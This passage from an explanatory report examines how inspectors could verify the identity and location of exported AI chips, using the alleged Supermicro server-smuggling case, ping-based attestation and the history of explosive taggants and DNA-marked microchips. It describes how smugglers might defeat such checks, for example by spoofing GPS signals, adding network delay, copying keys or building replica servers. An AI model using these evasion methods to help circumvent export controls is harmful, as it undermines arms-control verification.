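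Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had argued that documents Supermicro must give a grand jury could help the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. The company also dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. An earlier board investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading export controls. Gerut points out that the court records suggest the alleged smuggling was already under way by then.

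Other cases involve false paperwork. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) cites a report that Taiwan had indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China. The nine reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees.

### The same trick with plutonium

Suppose that the warehouse had held steel drums instead, each declared to contain a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium, and that someone had replaced the plutonium in one of them with lead. An inspector could test the drum without opening it. One metre from a drum that still held its plutonium, and so emitted about 56,000 neutrons per second, the transportable detector from the 1990 calculations would register

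56,000 / (4π × 1²) × 0.3 × 0.14 ≈ 187 neutrons per second

if the drum's wall absorbed very few. The background would add only about two per second, so the lead-filled drum would stand out almost at once. If the neighbouring drums held real plutonium, the inspector would have to move the suspect drum away from them first. Swapping the labels would not change the readings.

A cheat could try to imitate the radiation. About 24 billionths of a gram of californium-252, which emits neutrons very intensely, would produce the same neutron count. That might pass a check with a neutron counter, but a gamma-ray spectrum would lack plutonium's peaks. The cheat could then add a few grams of real plutonium to supply the peaks, which is one reason nuclear inspectors also weigh and seal containers. Still, this deception is harder than the alleged one with the servers, which required copies of the cases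 and a hair dryer, because it requires radioactive material and some knowledge of physics.

### Tests that would have exposed the replicas

Since the replicas did not work, an inspector could have exposed them in several ways.

| Test | What would expose a replica | How a smuggler could prepare for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh it | An empty case is much lighter than a real server, which weighs around 100 kilograms | Add steel or sand |
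| X-ray or open it | The processors and heat sinks are missing | Install broken or obsolete boards |
| Switch it on | It does not start, or it draws too little power | Hide a cheap computer and a heater inside |
| Run a benchmark | A demanding calculation takes far too long | Send the calculation to a real AI server elsewhere |

An inspector could also ask each chip for a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it, which a replica would not have.

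A benchmark is a standard calculation used to measure a computer's speed. For example, an inspector could give the server two large square tables of random whole numbers and ask for their matrix product. For tables with n rows and n columns, the usual method takes about 2n³ operations, or 250 trillion when n is 50,000. An H100 working at 500 trillion operations per second, well below its peak, would finish in half a second. An ordinary processor working at one trillion per second would need more than four minutes.

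The inspector can check the answer without repeating the whole calculation. She picks a random column of zeros and ones, x, and tests whether

A(Bx) = Cx

This check takes only about 6n² operations, or 15 billion, which a laptop can manage. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 checks with different columns is less than one in a million. The inspector also has to disconnect the server from any network, or a real H100 in another country could do the work.

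Passing the benchmark proves that the server has enough computing power, but not that it is the server on the invoice. To check its identity, the inspector would need a fingerprint recorded in advance, such as the one Tee and Happel measured on H200s.

Testing a server takes much longer than holding a detector next to a drum. Someone has to unpack it, connect a power supply of up to 10 kilowatts and load the software. Inspectors would therefore test only a sample, chosen at random so that the owner cannot steer them to the real servers. If a share f of the servers are fake and the inspectors test n of them, the chance of missing every fake is about

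(1 − f)ⁿ

If nearly all the servers in the warehouse were replicas, as prosecutors allege, testing one or two would have been enough to find a fake. If one in ten is fake, inspectors need to test 29 servers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred is fake, they need to test 299, which would take about 150 hours at half an hour per server.

Small diversions are much harder to catch. Two H100 servers are enough to build the largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered. If an owner replaced two of 5,000 such servers with replicas, inspectors would have to test about 3,880 servers to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding a replica. If they found one, they would know only that the real server was gone, not where it went.

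### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they suspected might illegally end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report summarised by Fortune (2025). The shipments reportedly involved servers from Dell and Supermicro. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller, and agents sometimes used both together. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, but their use in chip shipments is relatively new.

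Unlike a label, a tracker can provide evidence of its location without relying on the buyer's account. It typically works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over a mobile network. A steel container can block both signals, so the record may have gaps until someone unloads the goods. The battery also limits how long the tracker can report. A smartphone-sized battery storing 20 watt-hours would last for about 1,200 reports if each used one watt for a minute. That is 50 days of hourly reports, even if the tracker uses no power in between. This could be long enough to follow a shipment, but a registry would need to track the chips for years.

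The authorities used the trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation, to build cases against smugglers. Even one tracker that reaches China can be valuable for this purpose, but it would not reveal how many other servers had been smuggled there.

A tracker also shows only the location of whatever it is attached to, which may not be the chip. A tracker that agents hide in the carton or inside the server's case gets left behind when a smuggler changes the carton or someone removes the processors from the case. A smuggler can also search for trackers by hand or listen for their radio signals.

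In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the real servers travelled to China in unmarked boxes, while the replicas sat in Supermicro boxes. A tracker in one of the original boxes would probably have stayed in Southeast Asia. If the smugglers had reused that box for a replica, the tracker's location reports would have supported their claim that the real server was still there.

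## Chips that prove their identity and location

Smugglers can remove trackers and labels from a chip, so it would help inspectors if the chip itself could prove its identity and approximate location. Many AI chips can already do part of this, using a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside them. The key gives the chip an engineered signature that an inspector can request over the internet. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

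### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a chip's proof of its identity or state, signed with a secret key stored inside it. It uses a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. Producing a signature takes the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. The process has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the factory stores a private key in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. (Some designs derive the key from a physical unclonable function instead.) The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key and the chip's serial number.
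2. Later, a server that the inspectors trust sends the chip a long random number, called the challenge.
3. The chip combines the challenge with its private key and sends back the result, which is the signature.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key, then checks the manufacturer's records to see which chip that key belongs to.

An example with very small numbers shows how the server can check a signature without having the private key. Suppose that the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the challenge is 5. The chip raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder:

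5⁷ = 78,125 = 2,367 × 33 + 14

The signature is therefore 14. The server raises 14 to the power of 3 and again divides by 33:

14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5

The remainder is 5, the original challenge, so the signature is genuine. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real keys have a hundred digits or more, which makes such a search hopeless. Many chips also use a different formula.

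As with the seeds for a device fingerprint, the challenge has to be new each time, so that the owner cannot replay an old reply.

A chip can also calculate a checksum of its firmware, a number that changes if anyone alters even a single character, and sign it along with the challenge. The inspector can then tell whether the chip is running the manufacturer's firmware or a tampered version.

### From a delay to a distance

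A signed reply proves that the key is somewhere on the network. To limit where, the server also times the reply, a method known as ping-based location verification. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The challenge has to travel to the chip and the signature has to travel back, so if the whole exchange takes T milliseconds,

greatest possible distance = 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T kilometres

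A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The server does the timing, so tampering with the chip's clock does not affect the result. The measured time includes the time the chip takes to calculate the signature, and each millisecond of that adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. The server could safely subtract the signing time only if the owner could not make the chip sign faster.

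An owner can easily delay the reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour. This enlarges the circle around the server, so a slow reply rules out very little, but the chip is still inside the circle. The owner cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it, so a fast reply rules out every place beyond a certain distance. If several servers time the same chip, it must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

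Using the delays to estimate the chip's location is riskier. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an experiment in which attackers shifted an estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres just by adding delays, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Ordinary internet delays are also a poor guide to distance. In the measurements used in the report, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

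### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the method with a Japanese company that buys an AI chip it is allowed to use in Japan but not to send to China. In one scenario the company installs the chip in Tokyo, and in the other it secretly resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The nearest trusted server is in Osaka. The times in the table come from real measurements between data centres in these cities, converted here from one-way to round-trip times.

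| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the reply reaches Osaka | 9.3 ms | 48.5 ms |
| Greatest possible distance through fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Greatest possible distance at the speed of light in a vacuum | 1,400 km | 7,272 km |

The fibre calculation narrowly rules out China as the Tokyo chip's location. The nearest corner of China, close to where it meets Russia and North Korea, is about 950 kilometres from Osaka. Part of North Korea is inside the circle, though IAPS considers it extremely unlikely that a chip there would have such a fast connection. A server in Tokyo would leave a wider margin.

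The second chip's circle covers Japan, most of China and much else. The chip could be in China, but a chip in Tokyo with a very poor connection could produce the same delay. Either way, the company has failed to show that the chip is where it should be, so the inspectors have a reason to investigate.

The buyer in Shanghai could speed up the connection somewhat by leasing a private line, which avoids much of the detouring and queuing of ordinary internet traffic. IAPS estimates that one strand of "dark fibre" (spare fibre in an existing cable) costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month to lease. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so a perfectly straight fibre would cut the round trip from 48.5 milliseconds to 13.6, which is still slower than the Tokyo chip's 9.3. The buyer could therefore fool inspectors who accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds because ordinary traffic from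 Shanghai takes longer. Inspectors have to base the time limit on the distance to the nearest forbidden place, which here means about 9.5 milliseconds.

Radio and laser links are faster than fibre because signals in air travel at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond. In theory, a signal could make the round trip between Shanghai and Osaka over a straight radio or laser link in 9.1 milliseconds, slightly less than the Tokyo chip needs. The link would have to cross the sea and add almost no delay of its own. IAPS doubts that this is feasible, because the signal loses time whenever it passes between fibre and radio or laser equipment. Inspectors could rule out the possibility by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but then the chip in Tokyo would fail too, because its reply time would allow a distance of up to 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, which includes Shanghai.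 Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS suspects that this stricter rule would fail to clear permitted chips perhaps more than half the time.

The method works better when the forbidden country is far away. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, while the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000. If a server in Singapore required a reply within 12 milliseconds, no chip in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland could pass, even with a perfect radio link. A signal to Kuala Lumpur and back would take only 3 milliseconds through a straight fibre, which leaves 9 for detours and calculating the signature. But Gdańsk, in Poland, is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdańsk would have to receive the reply within 1 millisecond, including the time to calculate the signature.

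### Why satellite positioning suits data centres poorly

A phone can find its position to within a few metres, so a method with an error of hundreds of kilometres may look primitive. Phones are precise because they usually have a clear signal and an owner who wants the right answer. IAPS compares three ways of locating a chip:

| Method | What happens | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
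| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The chip calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Researchers forged the signals for about $200 |
| Network surroundings | The chip reports nearby mobile masts, Wi-Fi networks or its internet address | 50–500 m | A researcher deceived such a system for less than $120 |
| Timed replies | Trusted servers time the chip's signed replies | 10–1,000 km | Low precision, and someone has to run the servers |

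Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so a transmitter close to the receiver can imitate them. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without its instruments registering anything unusual. A chip that relied on GPS could sign its position with a valid key and still be wrong, because the signature would protect the report but not the satellite signals used to calculate the position.

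Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of data centres. The owner would have to put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the servers. Anyone who wanted to cheat could then disconnect the antenna and feed false signals into the cable. Receivers that resist forgery exist, but they typically need extra parts, such as several antennas, which IAPS thinks are unlikely to fit on an AI chip.

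### What a network of servers would cost

According to IAPS, chips such as the H100 already contain security modules that could probably sign location challenges after a firmware update. The main expense would be the servers. IAPS estimates that a few dozen would be enough to check that chips are outside the restricted countries, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

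It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that, but calls these figures extremely tentative. Fifty servers would then cost between about $0.4 million and $1.1 million over three years, so the total is plausible if the per-server figures are. A later IAPS estimate quoted by Transformer is far higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers costing roughly $25,000 each annually. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

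In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article in which Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's technical staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account is not conclusive on its own, because he co-sponsored a bill that would require tracking and has nothing from Nvidia in writing. However, Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s, using servers rented from Google. The idea has therefore been tested, though the demonstration does not show how often the system would raise false alarms with millions of chips.

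### Timed replies compared with inspections

In October 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of how US officials could check where exported chips are. Feldgoise summarised it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner. The study covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS and network surroundings as well as timed replies.

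The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The Supermicro case suggests why video is weak proof, since a broker allegedly filmed the replicas for an auditor who was elsewhere.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two remaining methods and calculated what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. A rough calculation makes this result believable. If a network of servers cost $12.5 million a year and could check all 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the annual cost would be about 62 cents per chip. An inspector who needs half an hour to test a server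 can test only 16 in an eight-hour day, and flights and hotels add to the cost.

The simulation's ten million scenarios can cover many combinations of prices and smuggling rates, but they cannot show how smugglers would respond to a system that nobody has yet used against them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies have "serious limitations" and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them mainly to give BIS leads and to make smuggling more expensive. The study recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and it treats physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

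### What Nvidia has released

Nvidia already offers software that does some of this. In December 2025, it announced an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, now called Fleet Intelligence. A program on each server reports the temperature, power use and errors of its GPUs to an online dashboard. The program cannot change the GPUs' settings. Nvidia also said in the announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

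The service also estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the result as about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That may be good enough for an operator mapping its own equipment. An inspector would need the stricter calculation, which gives a maximum distance, because a dishonest owner can distort an estimate by adding delay.

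When Nvidia made the service generally available in 2026, it included attestation, which works as follows:

1. The program on the server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

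The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks. It works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it cannot attest them. The location demonstration used H100s, so this restriction comes from the service rather than the hardware, but it still excludes many of the chips an agreement would have to cover.

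On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

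Honest owners can benefit from such software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would let them prove that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer, which could make export rules less burdensome. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who said that if promising to install the software helps his customers get approval for their GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

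### What the proof depends on

A chip can prove its location only if it is switched on, connected to a network and allowed to answer. A chip in a smuggler's warehouse meets none of these conditions. A chip in a data centre that is cut off from the internet can't answer either, and some owners disconnect their data centres for legitimate security reasons. The rules an owner has agreed to determine what inspectors may conclude from a missing reply.

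The private key also has to stay secret. If smugglers copied it, a cheap computer in Tokyo could sign on behalf of a chip in Shanghai, and its replies would arrive in time. Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys. They therefore suggest identifying the chip by its device fingerprint, which is harder to copy to another machine than a key. But their fingerprint program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and a 1 per cent uncertainty in that time would make the distance estimate uncertain by 2,900 kilometres, so the program would somehow have to run outside the timed exchange.

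Attackers could also target the trusted servers. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers was enough to shift an estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Servers close to a forbidden country give the tightest limits on distance, but that country's agents could reach any server inside its borders. IAPS therefore expects timed replies to deter companies that fear being caught, but not to stop a determined state every time.

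Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale. That objection is weaker, because an occasional ping would be enough to show that a chip had moved to another country. The Singapore example is harder to answer, because a customer can rent the chip over the internet while it stays where it should be. BIS issued separate rules on such remote access in November 2026.

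## Earlier rules that made manufacturers mark explosives and microchips

A chip can sign a reply only while it has power and a network connection, but a marker doesn't have to be electronic. Two earlier rules required chemical or biological markers in products that inspectors struggled to detect or authenticate. The 1991 Montreal Convention requires states to make manufacturers add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. From 2012, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces, required plant DNA on certain microchips.

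### Why plastic explosives were hard to detect

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. The bombers used plastic explosive, a mouldable mixture of a powerful explosive and a binder. Three months after the bombing, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, set up a group of explosives experts, and 39 states signed the resulting convention on 1 March 1991.

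A vapour detector draws in air and tests it for molecules of explosive. The US National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) explains why this failed with C-4, a common military plastic explosive. C-4 is 91 per cent RDX, which hardly evaporates. Its vapour pressure at 25 degrees Celsius is 1.4 billionths of a torr, while normal air pressure is 760 torr. Even in a closed box saturated with RDX vapour, only about two molecules in every trillion would be RDX.

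The remedy was to add something that evaporates faster. In the late 1970s scientists had noticed that many explosives were easy to detect because they happened to contain traces of a volatile contaminant, ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN). ICAO's experts evaluated 20 to 30 compounds and came to prefer another one, known as DMNB, with a vapour pressure of 0.00207 torr. Compared with RDX, that is

0.00207 / 0.0000000014 ≈ 1.5 million times as high

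DMNB also has no known industrial use, so a detector is unlikely to meet it anywhere else.

### What the convention requires

ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) bans making unmarked plastic explosives and moving them across borders, with some exceptions for armed forces and police. Manufacturers must mix one of three markers evenly through the explosive, so that a piece cut from a block still contains it.

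| Marker | Minimum share of the explosive's mass | Experience with it |
|---|---|---|
| DMNB | 1.0% (0.1% until 2005) | The experts' preferred marker |
| EGDN | 0.2% | The Czech makers of Semtex gave it up in 1995 because of fumes in the factory |
| para-Mononitrotoluene (p-MNT) | 0.5% | Has a distinct smell and gives workers headaches |

The parties removed a fourth marker from the list in 2002. In the 1990s, marking with DMNB added about $0.40 to the $11 to $20 price of a pound of C-4, an increase of 2 to 4 per cent.

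Old stock was harder to deal with than new production. A state that joins has three years to use up, destroy, mark or disable unmarked civilian explosives, and fifteen years to do the same with military and police stocks. No deadline applies to explosives built into shells, mines and other military devices before the state joins or within three years afterward.

Each state's deadlines run from the date the convention takes effect for it. It took effect for the first group of states, including the United States, in June 1998, so the US military deadline was June 2013. Russia's was November 2022. ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) records that Iran joined on 30 June 2026, so its military has until August 2041.

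In April 2023, ICAO listed 156 parties to the convention, of which 25 had declared that they manufacture plastic explosives. China has not joined, although the convention applies in Hong Kong. Israel and Pakistan signed it in 1991 but had not ratified it.

### Whether marking worked

The marker works well. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, researchers hid small amounts of marked C-4 in a suitcase with 11 pounds (5 kilograms) of bedsheets, and a cheap portable detector readily picked up the DMNB. In other suitcase tests, commercial detectors found markers at a concentration of 0.1 per cent but could not detect the explosives' own non-volatile ingredients. Before the convention took effect, manufacturers had already shown that marking was practical. Horacek, Mostak and Stancl (2001), in *Detection of Plastic Explosives*, report that full-scale marking of explosives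 including Semtex began in 1991.

The marker's effect on bombings is much less clear. No one appears to have published a count of bombs that screeners found because of the marker, and better X-ray machines or stricter baggage rules could also explain any fall in attacks on aircraft.

Bombers can also stockpile unmarked explosives before a deadline, obtain them from a country without a marking rule, or make their own from common chemicals. The 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, for example, consisted mainly of fertiliser and fuel, which the convention does not cover. Explosives based on ammonium nitrate cost about $0.10 a pound in the 1990s, so adding even 0.1 per cent DMNB would have raised the price by about 20 per cent. Wide use would also have spread DMNB through the environment and caused false alarms. The National Research Council therefore warned that the absence of a marker does not show that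 a package is safe.

### Plant DNA on microchips

The Defense Logistics Agency wanted to authenticate chips, not find hidden ones. Counterfeiters strip used chips from scrapped circuit boards, clean them and sell them as new, sometimes with false markings. These chips may pass a quick test but fail later in a weapon.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962* (2012) announced that chips in FSC 5962, the military's supply class for microcircuits, would need DNA marks from 15 November 2012. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) explains that suppliers could mix the DNA into the ink they used to label chips, or add an invisible mark. Each supplier needed its own DNA sequence from Applied DNA Sciences or one of its licensees. The rule covered only loose chips sold directly to the agency, not chips already mounted on circuit boards.

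Reading the mark takes two steps. An inspector can quickly check for the presence of a marker with an ultraviolet or infrared detector, but this does not read the DNA. For that, someone wipes the chip with a swab and sends the swab to a laboratory. Applied DNA Sciences' *DNA Marking and Authentication* describes how the laboratory copies the DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Each cycle can double the number of copies, so a single molecule could become

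2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

after 30 cycles. The copying starts only if the laboratory adds short pieces of DNA, called primers, that match the mark. A laboratory that doesn't know the sequence therefore can't run the test.

In trials, one American manufacturer marked about 14,000 chips and a factory abroad marked more than 350,000. The agency also had an independent laboratory try to defeat the DNA mark by chemical and mechanical means, and the laboratory failed. This is good evidence that the mark resists solvents and scraping, but the agency does not mention any attempt to copy the DNA.

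### What suppliers objected to

One of the Semiconductor Industry Association's main objections in *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC5962* (2012), a set of letters from the American chip industry, was that the marks could be copied. It argued that a counterfeiter could fool the quick test with a similar-looking material, or could take DNA from a genuine chip, clone it and put it on a fake. Applied DNA Sciences says its marks are impossible to copy. DNA sequencing has become far cheaper since 2012, which if anything strengthens the industry's objection.

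The letters also note that the DNA identifies only whoever applied it, who may not be the chip's maker. A distributor could unknowingly put genuine DNA on counterfeits already in its warehouse, making them look more trustworthy. Depending on a single supplier was also risky. In an August 2012 financial report, Applied DNA Sciences stated that it had enough money to operate until about November, when the requirement was due to begin.

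Lee Mathiesen, a manager at the chip manufacturer Lansdale Semiconductor, estimated the cost in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The microelectronics DNA marking moral dilemma* (2013). The agency's typical order was for fewer than 20 chips. Mathiesen assumed an order of 20 at $50 each, which would normally cost $1,000. Marking would change the chips enough to require new tests, which would destroy another 33. With $500 for marking and $5,000 for testing, the order would cost

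53 × $50 + $500 + $5,000 = $8,150

or about $407 per chip delivered. This leaves out start-up costs of $80,000, of which the agency would reimburse $68,000. The agency disagreed about the tests and thought that a manufacturer might need little more than a check that the mark resisted solvents. Without the $5,000 and the 33 extra chips, the order would cost $1,500. Most of Mathiesen's increase therefore comes from retesting, not from the DNA.

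Many manufacturers refused to use DNA marking. At an industry meeting in January 2013, 19 of the 21 represented were not pursuing it, and 13 of those ruled it out altogether. They could refuse because the agency was a tiny customer. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, less than 1 per cent of semiconductor sales went to the military, and manufacturers made only about 1 per cent of those military sales directly to the government.

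The agency then turned to independent distributors, whose chips were more likely to be counterfeit. In *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent*, McHale (2015) quotes Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics as saying that the share of these chips the agency bought from authorised suppliers had fallen from 80 to 20 per cent and that its costs had doubled in six quarters. Deisz's company competes with the independent distributors, so his figures need independent confirmation, but the agency did change its approach.

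### What became of the requirement

The agency stopped asking suppliers for DNA marks on 15 December 2014, as Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components* reports. The agency's own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, began marking the chips instead, so manufacturers no longer had to change their production. Mathiesen told McHale that the laboratory put the same DNA on every chip, regardless of supplier. If so, the mark now showed only that a chip had passed through the laboratory.

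Central marking seems to have been cheap. Applied DNA Sciences' *U.S. Defense Logistics Agency Exercises 1-Year Option Period* (2024) values the company's contract with the agency at up to $1.04 million over five years, or about $200,000 a year, excluding the cost of the agency's own staff.

The dependence on one company became a problem when Applied DNA Sciences left the DNA tagging business in February 2025, as its *APDN Sharpens Strategic Focus* (2025) states. In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency asked industry for alternatives. Its *Advanced Microcircuit Traceability and Counterfeit Mitigation Solutions for DLA* (2026) calls for a method that can mark up to 10,000 chips within seven days and trace each one to its original vendor. No public figures appear to show how many counterfeits DNA marking had caught by then.

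### Five points of comparison

| | Marked plastic explosive | DNA-marked microchip | AI chip that signs replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work without power? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the owner remove it? | Partly, with heat or a vacuum | Yes, by sanding the surface | The owner can disconnect the chip |
| Who can read it? | Anyone with a suitable vapour detector | A laboratory that knows the DNA sequence | Anyone with the public key, if the chip answers |
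| What happened to old stock? | Deadlines of 3 and 15 years, with military devices exempt | Distributors, and later the agency, could mark existing chips | Some chips could sign after a firmware update |
| What about producers outside the rule? | They can still make unmarked explosives, which members must keep out | They lost the agency's direct orders but kept their other customers | They could sell chips that do not sign |

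A marker needs to be hard to remove only if the owner would gain by removing it. A dealer who sands the DNA off a genuine chip makes it harder to sell to the agency, so that mark can be useful even if it is fragile. A bomber would gain by removing DMNB, which is one reason for requiring 1 per cent of it. Someone hiding AI chips would also gain by removing a marker.

The markers also differ in how much someone must know to check them. To test for a DNA mark, a laboratory needs part of the secret sequence, which could help someone forge the mark. DMNB is not secret, but the only reason to forge it is to cause false alarms. A chip's digital signature is better suited to inspections between rival states because checking it requires no secret.

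### Could an AI chip carry a similar marker?

A vapour marker would probably not last on a chip. The National Research Council cites a prediction that the marker DMNB would remain in an inch-thick (2.5-centimetre) block of C-4 for more than 20 years at 30 degrees, even with the top uncovered. But thin sheets lose it much faster. If the rate of loss depends on how quickly the marker diffuses to the surface, a layer one-tenth as thick loses it about 100 times as fast, so 20 years would become about ten weeks. The plastic around a chip might hold the marker better than C-4 does, but it is only a few millimetres thick and gets much hotter than 30 degrees. A sealed capsule that released the vapour slowly would last longer, but a smuggler could remove it.

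A radioactive marker would come closer to the signature of nuclear material. The National Research Council considered adding cobalt-60 to explosives or detonators. This isotope emits two gamma rays almost simultaneously, so a detector can ignore most of the single gamma rays in the background. In tests with detonator wires, detecting 5 nanocuries (185 decays per second) took about a minute, roughly ten times too long for a busy checkpoint.

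The same amount in an AI chip would emit about 370 gamma rays per second. With a typical background of 50,000 gamma rays per square metre per second, the signal would equal the background at

√(370 / (4π × 50,000)) ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 centimetres. Moving that point out to 10 metres would take about 0.85 millicuries per chip. Ten thousand such chips would contain 8.5 curies, more than the 5 curies a year that would have been enough to mark all commercial explosives and detonators in the United States. Safety rules would probably rule this out, and the signal would halve every 5.3 years.

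The explosives convention would not be a good model for an AI agreement even if chips carried a perfect physical marker. Screeners who find plastic explosive in a suitcase have almost certainly found something illegal, whereas an AI chip in a data centre is usually there lawfully. The convention also mainly helps states stop bombers that all of them regard as enemies. An AI agreement would have to reveal chips that a state itself might want to hide, including those held by its armed forces. The convention makes its largest exceptions for armed forces.

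## What follows when detectability depends on the manufacturer

Plutonium from a secret reactor emits the same gamma rays as plutonium from a declared one, whether or not its maker has joined any treaty. Inspectors can verify an AI chip's signed reply only if the designer gave the chip a key, the factory recorded the matching public key, and the owner lets the chip send the reply. Inspectors who rely on such replies therefore depend on companies and owners who may have reasons to hide a chip.

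### When a chip does not answer

An inspector with a neutron detector can rule out a kilogram of unshielded plutonium in a closed drum, regardless of how the drum is labelled. The inspector learns much less when a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and gets no reply. The chip may be off, broken, disconnected from the internet, or on its way to another country, or it may never have existed. The inspector can draw a conclusion from a missing reply only if a registry lists the chip and someone who has to account for it.

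Even then, most chips that don't respond to the server will have an innocent explanation. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 50, and 2 per cent of the rest are off or under repair in any given week. The server would find about 2,050 unresponsive chips, of which only one in 41 was smuggled. Waiting helps, because most chips that are off or under repair come back. If nine in ten of them respond within a month, about 200 will remain unresponsive alongside the 50 smuggled ones. One in five will then be smuggled, and inspectors could reasonably ask the owners to produce all 250.

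These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has yet run such a system on millions of chips. They show why a registry needs a rule for broken chips. A broken chip cannot sign anything, but its owner can still hand it over. If owners could remove chips from the registry by reporting them broken and thrown away, a smuggler would report smuggled chips that way. The registry should therefore remove a chip only after an inspector has seen it or watched someone destroy it.

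### Counting chips from the factory onwards

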